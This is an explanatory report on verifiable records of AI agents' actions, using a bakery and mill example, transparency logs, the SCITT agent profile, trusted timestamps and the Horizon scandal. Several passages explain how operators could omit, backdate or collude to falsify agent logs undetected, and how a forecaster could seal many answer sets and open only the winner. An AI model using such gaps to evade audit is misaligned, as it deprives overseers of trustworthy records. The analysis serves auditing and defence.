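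WoSign at first denied backdating any certificates, but PKI Consortium (2016) reports that it later admitted to backdating 64. According to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Firefox stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign and from StartCom, a CA that WoSign had bought without disclosing it. The ban applied to certificates with start dates after 21 October 2016. Because the two CAs still set those dates themselves, Mozilla threatened to drop both CAs permanently if it caught any more backdating.

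The receipts proved the case for only six certificates. For the other 56, Mozilla had to argue from weekdays, office hours and similar clues. The bakery would be in the same position if the software firm logged Monday's forecast on Friday, because the forecast could have been made on Monday or later. The bakery could avoid this by agreeing with the firm that a forecast doesn't count until it has a receipt.

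The second failure was an accident. On 30 June 2021 a monitoring service, Cert Spotter, downloaded 65,569,149 entries from a log called Yeti 2022 and calculated a top hash that didn't match the one the log had signed. Cert Spotter's operator, Andrew Ayer, explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that a single bit in the hash of one entry had flipped before the log signed the checkpoint, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

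Nobody could repair Yeti 2022, so it became read-only. Its signed checkpoint already covered the wrong hash, and finding a certificate to match that hash would have meant breaking SHA-256. The operator couldn't sign a corrected checkpoint either, because two different top hashes for the same number of entries would look like a split view. In a message to a mailing list about the logs, Ayer noted that an earlier log, Nimbus 2018, had survived a mismatch because its operator could still return entries that matched the signed checkpoint.

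An operational failure destroyed the database of Yeti 2022, a public certificate log. Rowley (2022), in *Yeti CT log database issue*, judged it practically impossible to recover because it held so many records. A receipt can outlive the log that issued it, but it doesn't contain the record itself. Browsers require certificates to have receipts from at least two logs, which protects websites when one log fails. Agents' records need the same redundancy, and the parties also need their own copies.

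In the third case, the logs worked but nobody acted on them. Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps devices find websites. Fina had no permission and later said it had been running internal tests. It put the certificates in public logs, but the first public complaint that Cloudflare lists came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Two days later, Youfu Zhang (2025) told Mozilla's mailing list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid.

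Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It runs public logs itself, as well as a monitor that alerts customers when a CA wrongly issues a certificate for their web addresses. But the alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1, and the filters produced too much noise for people to review, so Cloudflare hadn't switched on alerts for all its own addresses. It also misfiled the first two reports that outsiders sent it. Discovery depended on luck, because most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left these out.

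An unauthorized flour order could go unnoticed in a log that works perfectly. To catch it, whoever monitors the log must know what the bakery authorized, and few small bakeries will check the log regularly. They would need software that compares new entries with their mandates and bank payments and alerts them only to mismatches.

### The SCITT architecture

RFC 9943, an IETF standard from March 2026, extends Certificate Transparency to other kinds of signed statement. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, call the design SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). They wrote it for software, where a company could use it to publish a signed list of a program's components, for example, but they mention food supply as a possible later use.

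The party that makes a statement is the issuer, and the party that keeps the log is the transparency service. Registration works as follows:

1. The issuer signs the statement and submits it, or someone else submits it on the issuer's behalf.
2. The service checks the signature and the issuer's identity, and applies its own registration policy.
3. It adds the statement to the log.
4. It returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof, which anyone with the service's public key can check offline.

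The standard's sample receipt is for a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, like the flour example. The service must also register its policy in the log, so it cannot quietly change which statements it accepts. An issuer may register one statement with several services and get a receipt from each.

Registration proves that the issuer made the statement, but not that it is true. Issuers can also refuse to register some or all of their statements. To deal with missing entries, Birkholz and colleagues propose refusing any statement without a receipt from a trusted service. That works for the mill's offer, because the bakery can decline to order until it sees a receipt. It doesn't help with an action that the issuer wants to keep secret.

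Unless the service's policy guarantees otherwise, the order of entries in the log may also differ from the order of signing, because issuers sign first and register afterwards. The mill may have signed its withdrawal before the bakery signed its acceptance, even if the withdrawal appears below the acceptance in the log.

### A version for AI agents

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the SCITT architecture to AI agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft, and its April version expired on 15 October 2026. The operator signs a record of each important action, and an "evidence custodian" keeps the log and issues the receipts. The custodian must be independent of the operator and have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Emirdag considers the guarantees void if one organisation fills both roles.

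The operator must make exactly one record for every "material action", meaning one that does at least one of the following:

- transfers money or financial instruments,
- creates, changes or ends a legal obligation,
- reads, changes or sends regulated data,
- makes a decision that materially affects a person's rights or interests,
- commits another system to something that is hard to undo.

The €320 payment and the acceptance of the mill's offer clearly qualify. The forecast probably doesn't, although Emirdag recommends a broad reading that covers any action with outside consequences. None of the draft's standard action types covers predictions. That is unfortunate for the bakery, because it relies most on the operator's records for the forecast.

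The log is a hash chain. For each record, the operator computes

content hash = H(record),

chain hash = H(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time of action ‖ agent's identifier),

where H is SHA-256 and ‖ again means joining data end to end. The two hashes take up 32 bytes each, the time 8, and the identifier 4 bytes for its length plus the text itself. For an agent named "bakery-agent", that makes 88 bytes in all. The first record uses 32 zero bytes as the previous hash. Including the time and the identifier means that nobody can later move a record to another date or another agent without changing the chain hash.

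An auditor checks the content hash, the chain hash, the operator's signature and the sequence number, which must be one higher than the previous record's. Emirdag treats the chain hash in a receipt as equivalent to a Merkle inclusion proof. The chain hash fixes the record's position, but to connect a record with the end of a chain a million records later, the auditor needs data from every record in between. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs only about 20 hashes.

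None of these checks compares the record with what actually happened. If the software firm signs a record of a completed payment that never took place, the custodian accepts it because the signature is valid and the sequence number is right. If the firm leaves a payment out, it gives the next number to the next action it records. Emirdag argues that gaps in the numbering would expose suppressed records, but an omitted action leaves a gap only if it had already received a number. Zhao's proof about operators' logs also applies here, because the custodian receives the same records whether or not the unlogged payment happened.

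The rules on time have a similar weakness. The operator must submit a record within 300 seconds of capturing the action, and the action must not be later than the capture. But the draft doesn't limit how long before the capture the action may have happened. The firm could capture a payment on Thursday, backdate it to Monday and submit it at once, much as WoSign did with its start dates. The receipt would at least show the gap, because the custodian adds its own time of admission.

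The custodian and the operator could also conspire to invent, change or suppress records, and Emirdag accepts that someone who relies only on that custodian's receipts couldn't tell. Outside witnesses or a second custodian would make this harder. In another Internet-Draft, on a Checkpointed Local Log (2026), the operator keeps the log and sends only checkpoints to outside witnesses, who verify that each is consistent with the last. That would suit a firm that doesn't want to hand over its records, though the bakery would again have to ask the firm for the entries.

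### Ten entries out of twenty

Even if the operator registers everything, the bakery may not see it all, because the log can return ten valid entries and omit ten others. Consistency proofs don't detect this, since the omitted entries are still in the tree, unaltered.

This can happen by accident. Figuera points out that searches of a log usually run on a separate index, which may not cover the field in question. The missing entries may also be in another log that the bakery didn't think to search. He gives three remedies.

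The first is a signed answer from the log that lists the matching entries and certifies that the list is complete as of a certain log size. If the bakery later finds an eleventh entry from before that point, it has the log's signature on a false statement. Figuera hoped that SCITT's interface would develop in this direction. The May 2026 draft of *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) specifies how to fetch a service's keys, register a statement and collect the receipt, but none of these operations is a search.

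A signed answer can also include a proof. *A BUD You Can Count On* (2026), a paper about blockchain records, sorts entries by name before building the Merkle tree. To prove that a name is absent, the prover shows the two adjacent entries it would fall between, along with their positions. The same method can prove that a list is complete. If entries 101 to 120 in the sorted tree belong to the bakery's agent, and entries 100 and 121 belong to other agents, the bakery's agent has no other entries. An answer containing only ten of the twenty would have visible gaps. But an ordinary log is in order of arrival, so somebody has to build the sorted tree separately and check that it contains everything in the log.

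The second remedy is to download the whole log and search it locally. This gets around any filtering by the log company, but it means handling a lot of data. Receipts in Figuera's system, Sello, are 467 bytes each, so a log with as many entries as Yeti 2022 had when it broke would take up about 31 gigabytes. A firm that monitors on behalf of thousands of bakeries could handle that more easily than one bakery could.

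The third is to register every entry with several independent logs and query them all. A dishonest log operator then cannot hide an entry unless all the other operators hide it too. This is probably the most practical choice for small deals, since the bakery needs only a second receipt and no new kind of proof.

### Confidential entries and erasure

The mill won't want its competitors to read in a public log that it sells flour at €0.80. Certificates don't have this problem because they are meant for public use. *VCT* (2026), which proposes verifiable transcripts of conversations with AI models, says it couldn't simply copy Certificate Transparency, partly because outside monitors can inspect certificates but not private conversations.

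The log can store encrypted entries or only hashes. Figuera, for example, encrypts each entry so that only the agent's owner can read it. Either method keeps the price private, but it also excludes outsiders who might notice a problem, as they did with the certificates for 1.1.1.1. With encrypted entries, the bakery would have to do its own monitoring or give someone else the key.

Hiding the contents of the records still leaves the pattern of activity visible. Emirdag's records show the agent's identifier, the time and the sequence number outside the main record, so anyone with access to these details could see when and how often the bakery's agent makes deals. He recommends restricting access to them as strictly as access to the records. The log would then no longer be open to everyone, and the bakery would have to trust whoever decides on access.

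The Emirdag draft also lets the operator remove sensitive details before signing. A redaction receipt replaces them and gives the field's name, the SHA-256 hash of the original value, the policy behind the removal and the time. Anyone later shown the original value can confirm that it matches the hash. For payments, the draft requires at least one redaction receipt in every record.

Hashing doesn't protect short values well, because they are easy to guess. If the operator redacts the flour price, a competitor can hash every price from €0.01 to €10.00 and find which of the thousand results matches in well under a second. A 16-digit card number is barely safer if the first six and last four digits are known, since that leaves at most a million possibilities.

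The standard defence is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the value before hashing it, and to give the salt only to people allowed to check the value. Anyone without the salt then can't test a guess at the price against the hash. The redaction receipt in Emirdag's draft uses a plain hash of the original value and has no field for a salt.

Erasure is even harder. Emirdag's draft requires the custodian never to delete or change a record, and to use storage that physically or technically prevents overwriting. It also leaves requests to erase personal data to the custodian, but doesn't explain how to satisfy both duties. SCITT itself allows one kind of reversal, in which a service whose signing key has been stolen can roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts.

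A workable compromise is to store the contents elsewhere and put only a salted hash in the permanent log. To erase a record, its keeper deletes the contents and the salt. The old hash stays so that the log remains valid, as in Sharif's log format, but nobody can use it to test guesses about the contents. This may or may not satisfy a law on erasure. If the log holds an encrypted entry instead, the keeper can destroy the key, but the ciphertext stays public indefinitely and could become readable if someone breaks the encryption.

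Erasure of this kind also removes evidence. Once the contents are gone, an auditor can see that the software firm registered something on Monday but not whether it was a forecast of 400 kg or 250 kg. If the bakery has kept the forecast and the salt, it can still recompute the hash and prove which forecast was registered.

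## What does a trusted timestamp prove about a prediction or a promise?

A trusted timestamp is evidence from a party other than the author that certain data existed by a certain time. A transparency log's receipt can serve as one, but a dedicated timestamp takes less work because the outside party doesn't need to store the data or even see them. A timestamp shows only the latest time the data could have been created. If the software firm has its forecast of 400 kg timestamped at 10:00 on Monday, the agent may have produced the forecast at 9:59 or a month earlier, but not after 10:00.

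Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that to show a document is older than a given moment, its author must use it to cause an event that others can observe, such as the publication of its hash. To show that it is newer, the author must include something nobody could have predicted before then, such as Monday's closing price for wheat. A forecaster only has to show that a forecast is old enough, but a seller may also have to show that an offer is recent.

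### Linked timestamps, authorities and blockchains

A service that signs a hash together with the time could sign a false time for a friend. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, made this harder by linking each customer's certificate to those of strangers. Suppose the software firm makes the 57th request:

1. The firm sends the hash of its forecast, y₅₇, and its customer number, id₅₇.
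2. The service signs and returns the certificate C₅₇ = (57, t₅₇, id₅₇, y₅₇, L₅₇). Here t₅₇ is the time, and L₅₇ = (t₅₆, id₅₆, y₅₆, H(L₅₆)) links the certificate to the previous request.
3. After the 58th request, the service tells the firm which customer made it.

Anyone who doubts the date can ask customer 58 for a certificate, which must contain the firm's hash, then ask customer 59, and so on. To backdate a forecast on Friday, the service would have to insert the forecast's hash into certificates that other customers have held since Monday. It could only get around this by faking a chain of certificates longer than the doubter is willing to check. The blog post *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Photos from 2018 show Surety's then-current hash printed in The New York Times. To change that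 hash, a forger would have to replace every library's copy of the newspaper.

A timestamp authority is simpler but requires more trust. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, a standard better known as RFC 3161, set out the procedure:

1. The firm sends the hash, the name of the hash function and preferably a random number.
2. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It adds the time and a serial number and signs the result, called a token.
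3. The firm checks the signature, the hash and the time. If the token also contains its random number, it isn't a replay of an old reply.

With a public blockchain, the firm sends its hash to a free service such as OpenTimestamps. The service's "calendar" servers combine many people's hashes into one and put it in a Bitcoin transaction. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), an experiment on how AI models turn theories into software, sent each hash to three calendars. Of its 76 proofs, 71 had reached Bitcoin blocks when the researchers checked. For the other five, the researchers still had to trust the calendars' operators.

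| | Linked timestamps | RFC 3161 authority | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the bakery must trust | Enough other customers to keep honest certificates | The authority, its clock and its key | Most of the network's computing power |
| Precision | The gap between the previous request and the next one | A second or better, if the authority states it | An hour or two |
| If the service closes | Customers' certificates and any printed hashes remain | Old tokens stay valid if the authority retires its key properly | Proofs already in a block remain |
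| If someone steals the service's key | The links still limit backdating | Every token signed with that key becomes suspect | The proof doesn't depend on such a key |

A Bitcoin block appears about every ten minutes, but Bitcoin's rules allow its stated time to be wrong by an hour or more. That is accurate enough for Monday's forecast, but not for establishing whether the bakery accepted the mill's offer before the mill withdrew it. Even an authority's tokens may not establish which came first. If each token is accurate to within one second and the authority doesn't guarantee their order, Adams and colleagues allow an ordering only when the times are more than two seconds apart.

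When a timestamp authority closes and revokes its certificate, tokens issued before the revocation remain valid only if it gives a reason such as "cessation of operation". If it gives no reason, verifiers must treat all its tokens as invalid. If someone steals the signing key, the authority's records may help separate genuine tokens from forgeries, but having a second token from an unrelated authority is safer.

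### Sealing a forecast

Since a hash doesn't reveal its contents, a forecaster can commit to a forecast now and disclose it later. As with the flour price in a public log, it must add a salt, or competitors could guess the figure. The toy hash function can show how this works:

1. On Monday the firm picks a salt of 37 and adds it to the forecast of 400. It squares the sum, 437, and divides by 79, which leaves 26. It publishes and timestamps 26.
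2. After the week is over, it discloses 400 and 37.
3. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get 26.

If the firm claimed a forecast of 250 kg, the same salt would give 51. With this toy function, the firm could cheat by claiming a salt of 187, because 250 plus 187 is also 437, but SHA-256 prevents this.

Researchers already seal forecasts whose outcomes are years away. The *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025) publishes hashes of confidential forecasts for an undersea volcano and will release the documents after the next eruption. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) sealed six lists of topics that his software predicts will grow. The lists will be judged in 2029 and 2030. In the two latest lists, every line has its own 16-byte salt, so he can disclose one line without revealing the others.

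### Opening only the winner

Suppose the software firm wants to advertise its agent's skill. It picks ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether flour prices will rise in each of the next ten weeks. On Monday it seals each of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sets of answers, then waits ten weeks and opens the one that came true. The hash matches, the timestamp is genuine, and the agent seems to have been right ten times out of ten. An honest forecaster who is right 80% of the time would get all ten right in only 11% of attempts.

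The firm needs only one timestamp for all 1,024 sealed sets. It can put the sets in a Merkle tree and timestamp the top hash. Ten more hashes then connect the winning set to that timestamp, so counting timestamps won't expose the trick.

A firm could also seal only 32 sets, choosing each answer by coin flip. The chance that at least one set has eight or more correct answers is 83%.

The bakery is safe from this in its own dispute, as long as it received only one figure on Monday. Prospective customers are at risk because they see only the forecasts the firm chooses to open.

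### Complete logs, single entries and costly identities

One remedy is to require each forecaster to put every forecast in a single public log, with unopened entries counted as wrong. The firm would then have one perfect set and 1,023 failures. Gracia follows part of this approach. His lists always have twenty places, because a list that could grow until it contained a success would prove nothing. Lists he withdraws stay anchored, and he declares each withdrawal in a later file. But the timestamps don't identify the forecaster, and he keeps the files private, so outsiders couldn't detect a list he hadn't declared. The timestamps in *Does the way we write a theory change the program* have the same limitation, since they cannot rule out that a dishonest experimenter ran the model more often than reported.

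A log therefore helps only if customers know in advance which log counts. Otherwise, the firm could keep 1,024 logs under different names and advertise only one.

Another remedy is to accept only one entry per question from each forecaster. This is easier to enforce, since an organiser can reject the second entry without opening either one. It works better if forecasters must open their entries before the outcome is known, because they can't yet tell which ones to hide. But it also depends on the organiser knowing that two forecasters are not the same firm.

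The remaining obstacle is the cost of an identity. If each registration costs €50, covering all 1,024 sets costs €51,200, which is probably more than the advertisement is worth, but covering 32 sets costs only €1,600. Tying each entry to a registered company would be more effective than a fee, but it would exclude anonymous forecasters.

Using more questions also makes it harder to seal several sets of answers and reveal only the best one. Nobody can seal all 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sets of answers to 500 yes-or-no questions. If someone sealed three sets chosen by coin flips, the best would on average score only about two percentage points above 50%.

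### How AI forecasting contests keep their records

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that tests AI systems only on questions whose answers are not yet known. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) gives the current schedule. Every two weeks the organisers release 500 questions at midnight UTC, and teams have until 23:59:59 that day to upload their forecasts. The organisers publish the forecasts a day later and start scoring them after 14 days. Anyone who downloads the published files before scoring begins has a copy that would expose later changes.

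ForecastBench also limits omissions and repeated attempts. *The copier line*, an analysis of its data from August 2026, reports that a model must answer 95% of the questions to be ranked and that missing forecasts count as 50%. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that the benchmark accepts at most three submissions from one email address. Three entries on 500 questions leave little room for selective reporting, but it is easy to create more email addresses.

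Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses much shorter deadlines for its bot tournament. Its *FutureEval spring results* describe 297 scored questions in early 2026. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later, and each bot's last forecast before closing counted. Bots were ranked by the sum of their scores to reduce the influence of lucky streaks on a few questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut had the second-highest average among the top ten but came fifth because it forecast fewer questions. The *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) limits each user to one prize-eligible bot and requires bots to post their reasoning with every forecast. Metaculus may also inspect the bots' code.

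Both contests rely on the organiser's own clock and database. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, try to avoid this by using a public blockchain. An agent submits the hash

c = H(round number, forecasts, salt)

before a deadline, then discloses the forecasts and the 32-byte salt in a fixed period afterwards. A program on the blockchain checks that they match and later calculates the score. The sealing stops agents from copying each other. The results in the April paper are simulated, so they don't show how well the system withstands cheating.

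Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that agents cannot selectively report this track record. That holds for a single identity, but anyone who can generate a key pair can register. The service that forwards submissions allows each agent one entry per round, but an operator with 1,024 keys has 1,024 agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a small advantage over market prices takes about 350 forecasts at the usual 5% significance level. If none of the 1,024 agents had a real advantage, about 51 would still pass that test by luck, and the operator could advertise one of them.

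Another precaution is to score forecasts of continuous data only on values that did not yet exist when the forecast was made. *TS-Arena* (2025), a benchmark for models that forecast series such as energy use, accepts forecasts only before the true values exist. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a scheduled job predicts the carbon intensity of electricity for 96 hours from midnight, but it runs a few hours after midnight. A timestamp on the forecast would show which hours were already over and should be left out of the score.

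All these methods require waiting for events to resolve. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that live benchmarks can't produce a score until then, and that systems tested at different times answer different questions. Someone also has to decide whether a forecast came true, since a timestamp doesn't determine that.

### What a timestamp leaves open about a promise

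Suppose the bakery has a timestamp from Monday at 10:00 on an offer of flour at €0.80. The timestamp doesn't show that the mill wrote the offer, because the bakery could have written it and had it stamped. Under RFC 3161, the timestamping authority receives only a hash of the offer and must leave the requester's identity out of the token. Only the mill's signature can connect the offer to the mill, and the timestamp should cover that signature as well as the text.

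A timestamp on an offer also doesn't show that anyone accepted it. The bakery accepts in a separate message, which has its own signature and time. A timestamp on that message shows that it existed by that time, but doesn't show that the bakery sent it.

The timestamp also can't show that the offer was still open. If the mill withdrew it at 11:00, the 10:00 timestamp would still be valid. The mill could also timestamp a signed withdrawal at 10:05 and keep it secret, then produce it if wheat prices rise or delete it if they fall. This is selective opening again, with two possible outcomes instead of 1,024. To prevent this, the parties could agree that a withdrawal takes effect only when the bakery receives it.

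The mill's agent might also resend last month's price with a fresh timestamp. The bakery can avoid this by sending a random number with its request and requiring the mill to include it in the signed offer. The mill couldn't have known the number earlier, so it must have signed the offer after the request. Haber and Stornetta similarly argue that when timestamping is part of creating a record, as it can be for phone calls and financial transactions, it sets both an earliest and a latest possible date.

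### Stolen keys and backdated signatures

Suppose a thief copies the mill's signing key on Tuesday, and the mill discovers the theft and revokes the key at noon on Thursday. On Friday the thief signs an offer of flour at €0.50 and dates it Monday. The signature is mathematically valid, and the date on the offer is before the revocation.

The remedy is to ignore the signer's date and use the time from an outside clock. Adams and colleagues give this procedure in an appendix to RFC 3161. The verifier checks three things:

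- the timestamp is valid and covers the signature,
- the signer's certificate was in force at the stamped time,
- any revocation came after the stamped time.

The thief can't get a Monday timestamp on Friday, so the forged offer fails. A genuine offer that the mill stamped on Monday remains valid after the revocation.

Figuera applies the same rule to receipts of agents' actions, using the time at which a transparency log added each receipt. Someone who steals a service's key can put false dates in its receipts but can't change when the log received them. He presents the rule as new for transparency logs and agents' receipts, although RFC 3161 applied the same logic to timestamp authorities in 2001. Mozilla also used log receipts to catch WoSign's backdating.

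The rule doesn't help between the theft on Tuesday and the revocation at noon on Thursday, when the thief can sign offers and get genuine timestamps for them. In Figuera's system, owners may also use a day-old copy of the list of revoked keys, so they could accept a bad signature for up to a day longer. RFC 3161 suggests that the parties' policy can set a period for reporting stolen keys, and that the parties may not be sure a signature is valid until that period ends. For a flour order, it might be reasonable to wait a few hours before paying, but not a week.

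The mill could also abuse the rule. If flour prices jump, it could claim on Thursday that someone stole its key the previous Sunday, which would cancel its own Monday offer. A revocation should therefore take effect when the mill publishes it, as recorded by an outside clock. If the mill says the theft happened earlier, it should have to prove that separately.

### Renewing old timestamps

Haber and Stornetta warned in 1991 that timestamps are more vulnerable to broken cryptography than some other records. If someone breaks the hash function behind a timestamp, all the earlier timestamps become doubtful, whereas electronic payments already made still stand after the function that authenticated them is broken.

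Their solution is to renew timestamps before this happens. Suppose the bakery and the mill sign an eight-year supply contract in 2026. A few years later, whoever keeps it would do the following:

1. Collect the contract, the signatures, the old timestamp and the evidence that the certificates were valid at the time.
2. Compute one hash over all of this with a newer hash function.
3. Get a new timestamp on that hash, from a service that uses newer cryptography.

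In 2034 the new timestamp would show that the old one existed while forging it was still impractical, so the 2026 date could still be trusted. The new hash should cover the contract as well as the old timestamp, because otherwise a forger who had broken the old hash function might be able to substitute another contract.

Renewal requires some warning, and AI has made warnings less dependable. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for signatures that would resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours of work and about $100,000 in usage costs, although experts had already reviewed the scheme for two years. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next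 day. In September the website PostQuantum.com reported that someone had used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number, which is still far shorter than the 1,200-digit keys described earlier.

An attack on a signature scheme would affect some kinds of timestamp more than others. An RFC 3161 token depends on the authority's signature, so a forger who broke that scheme could issue tokens with any date. Haber and Stornetta's hash links limit backdating even without signatures, and a Bitcoin proof also depends mainly on hashes. A broken hash function would be worse because it would undermine all three.

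Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings on the weaknesses they announced on 5 December, which makes attacks harder but may leave record-keepers unable to tell which timestamps to renew. For an eight-year contract, the parties should get both an authority's token and a blockchain proof at the start, and renew them on a fixed schedule. For the €320 flour order, one timestamp is enough.

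## What happens when a platform keeps the only record?

Outside logs and timestamps help only people who set them up before the deal. Few flour buyers will do this, so in a dispute most will depend on whatever the platforms have stored.

### What each kind of platform keeps

The software firm behind the bakery's agent probably pays a company such as OpenAI for access to a model, which makes that company a sixth record-holder in the deal. The table draws on the developer documentation of OpenAI, Amazon's marketplace and the payment company Stripe, as it stood in 2025.

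| | AI provider (OpenAI) | Marketplace (Amazon) | Payment company (Stripe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Prompts, the model's answers and the actions the model requested | Orders, prices and delivery status | Charges, refunds, fees and payouts, plus a notice of each event |
| How long customers can retrieve it | 30 days by default for stored responses | Two years through the sellers' interface | 30 days for event notices, longer for entries in the account's balance |
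| Who can obtain it | The developer whose account made the request | The seller and the buyer, each for their own orders | The business that holds the account |
| Who can delete it | The developer can delete a stored response or switch storage off | Amazon; sellers' software must normally delete buyers' personal details 30 days after delivery | The business cannot delete a balance entry, only offset it |

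OpenAI also kept separate logs for detecting abuse, normally for up to 30 days. Anthropic's policy for business customers was similar, except that Anthropic could keep conversations that broke its rules for up to two years. If the bakery first complains about Monday's ordinary flour forecast six weeks later, the provider may have no record of it left.

Even within the 30 days, the bakery can't ask OpenAI for the record, because the account belongs to the software firm. The firm can retrieve the response or delete it.

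The law fills some of these gaps. EU data protection law gives individuals a right to a copy of their personal data, but a bakery that is a company has no such right. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires platforms to give buyers and sellers free access to data from their own activity, but it covers only a few very large platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, and not a small marketplace for bakery supplies. Payment firms in the EU must keep transaction records for five years after a customer relationship ends, to help investigators trace dirty money. That duty preserves the record of the €320 but doesn't entitle the bakery to search it.

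### Why people rely on platforms anyway

Spending more than a few euros on evidence makes no sense for a €320 order. The marketplace has to store the order to run its business, so its record costs the bakery and the mill nothing extra. The record covers both sides of the deal, and an employee can find it by order number in seconds.

A marketplace can also determine whether the mill's withdrawal or the bakery's acceptance came first if both pass through its servers, because a single system receives them. Two separate timestamps may not be enough to establish that order.

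Reputation gives some protection too. A marketplace that handles a million orders gains almost nothing by falsifying one of them for the mill, and it could lose many customers if someone found out. But I would not extend that argument to disputes in which the marketplace itself may owe money. If its software turned an order for 400 kg into one for 4,000 kg, the marketplace could alter the record to avoid paying for the mistake, and a customer who kept no copy would struggle to prove the alteration.

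Platforms also see less than their records suggest. The AI provider can see that the model asked for a payment, but not whether the software firm's program carried out the request. The payment service can see that €320 was transferred, but has no information about the flour. The marketplace may mark the order "delivered" only because the mill clicked a button.

Platforms change their records for good reasons, such as refunds and typing errors, but the method determines whether the earlier version stays visible. A Stripe refund adds a new entry and leaves the original charge in place, as a bookkeeper would. An order page, however, may show only the current state. If someone changes the delivery date from Friday to Monday, the bakery can't tell later that it promised Friday.

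### Horizon and the computer that courts believed

Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches of the Post Office, a state-owned British company. From the late 1990s they did their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and in many cases prosecuted. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts reported convictions from 1999 to 2015 at more than 900, compared with 90 in the 11 years before.

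Many of the shortfalls Horizon reported did not exist. In 2015, at an outlet of the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, it counted one £8,000 cash delivery four times, making the branch appear £24,000 short. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

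Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, contested a shortfall of about £26,000 in a civil case that ended in 2007. He had called the Post Office's helpline 91 times and could not afford a lawyer. The judge held that Castleton had to disprove the accounts because he had signed them. Castleton lost and became liable for £321,000 in costs. But his signatures were weak evidence that he agreed with the accounts, because Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had no option for disputing a figure, and subpostmasters had to accept the figure to open for business in the next accounting period.

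English law made such records easier to use. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript from the House of Lords, sets out the earlier rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that

- nobody had used the computer improperly,
- it had been operating properly at all material times,
- any faults had not affected its output.

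The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, provisionally proposed in 1995 to repeal section 69 without replacing it (Christie, *The Law Commission and section 69*, 2023). Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

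The subpostmasters had no practical way to get that evidence. Computer Weekly points out that they had to say what was wrong with Horizon without access to the system, while the Post Office, which had access through Fujitsu, had no matching duty to reveal what might be unreliable.

The presumption was only one cause. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), it relied on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon's problems and disclose them to the defence. Section 69 might not have exposed the bugs, because a certificate from someone responsible for the computer could satisfy it, and a Fujitsu employee could have signed one in good faith.

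### Where the reform stands

Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute in May 2024 but has not abolished the legal presumption that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence on the presumption closed on 15 April 2025. Almost a year later, the opposition's Lord Keen was still asking what had come of it, according to Parallel Parliament.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to remove the presumption. It would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister about countries with stricter rules. France requires proof that digital evidence is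 reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols first. Lord Arbuthnot observed that criminal justice continued to function in those countries.

The people who write the rules were more worried about the practical burden. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The concern is fair because almost every prosecution includes a phone record or a till receipt. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate, but its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them only as encouraging compliance with conditions that already exist for hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer.

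Even that change had not become law by the summer. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, skip from Part 18 to Part 24, so they do not amend Part 20, which covers hearsay. Neither the bill nor the new rules had removed the presumption.

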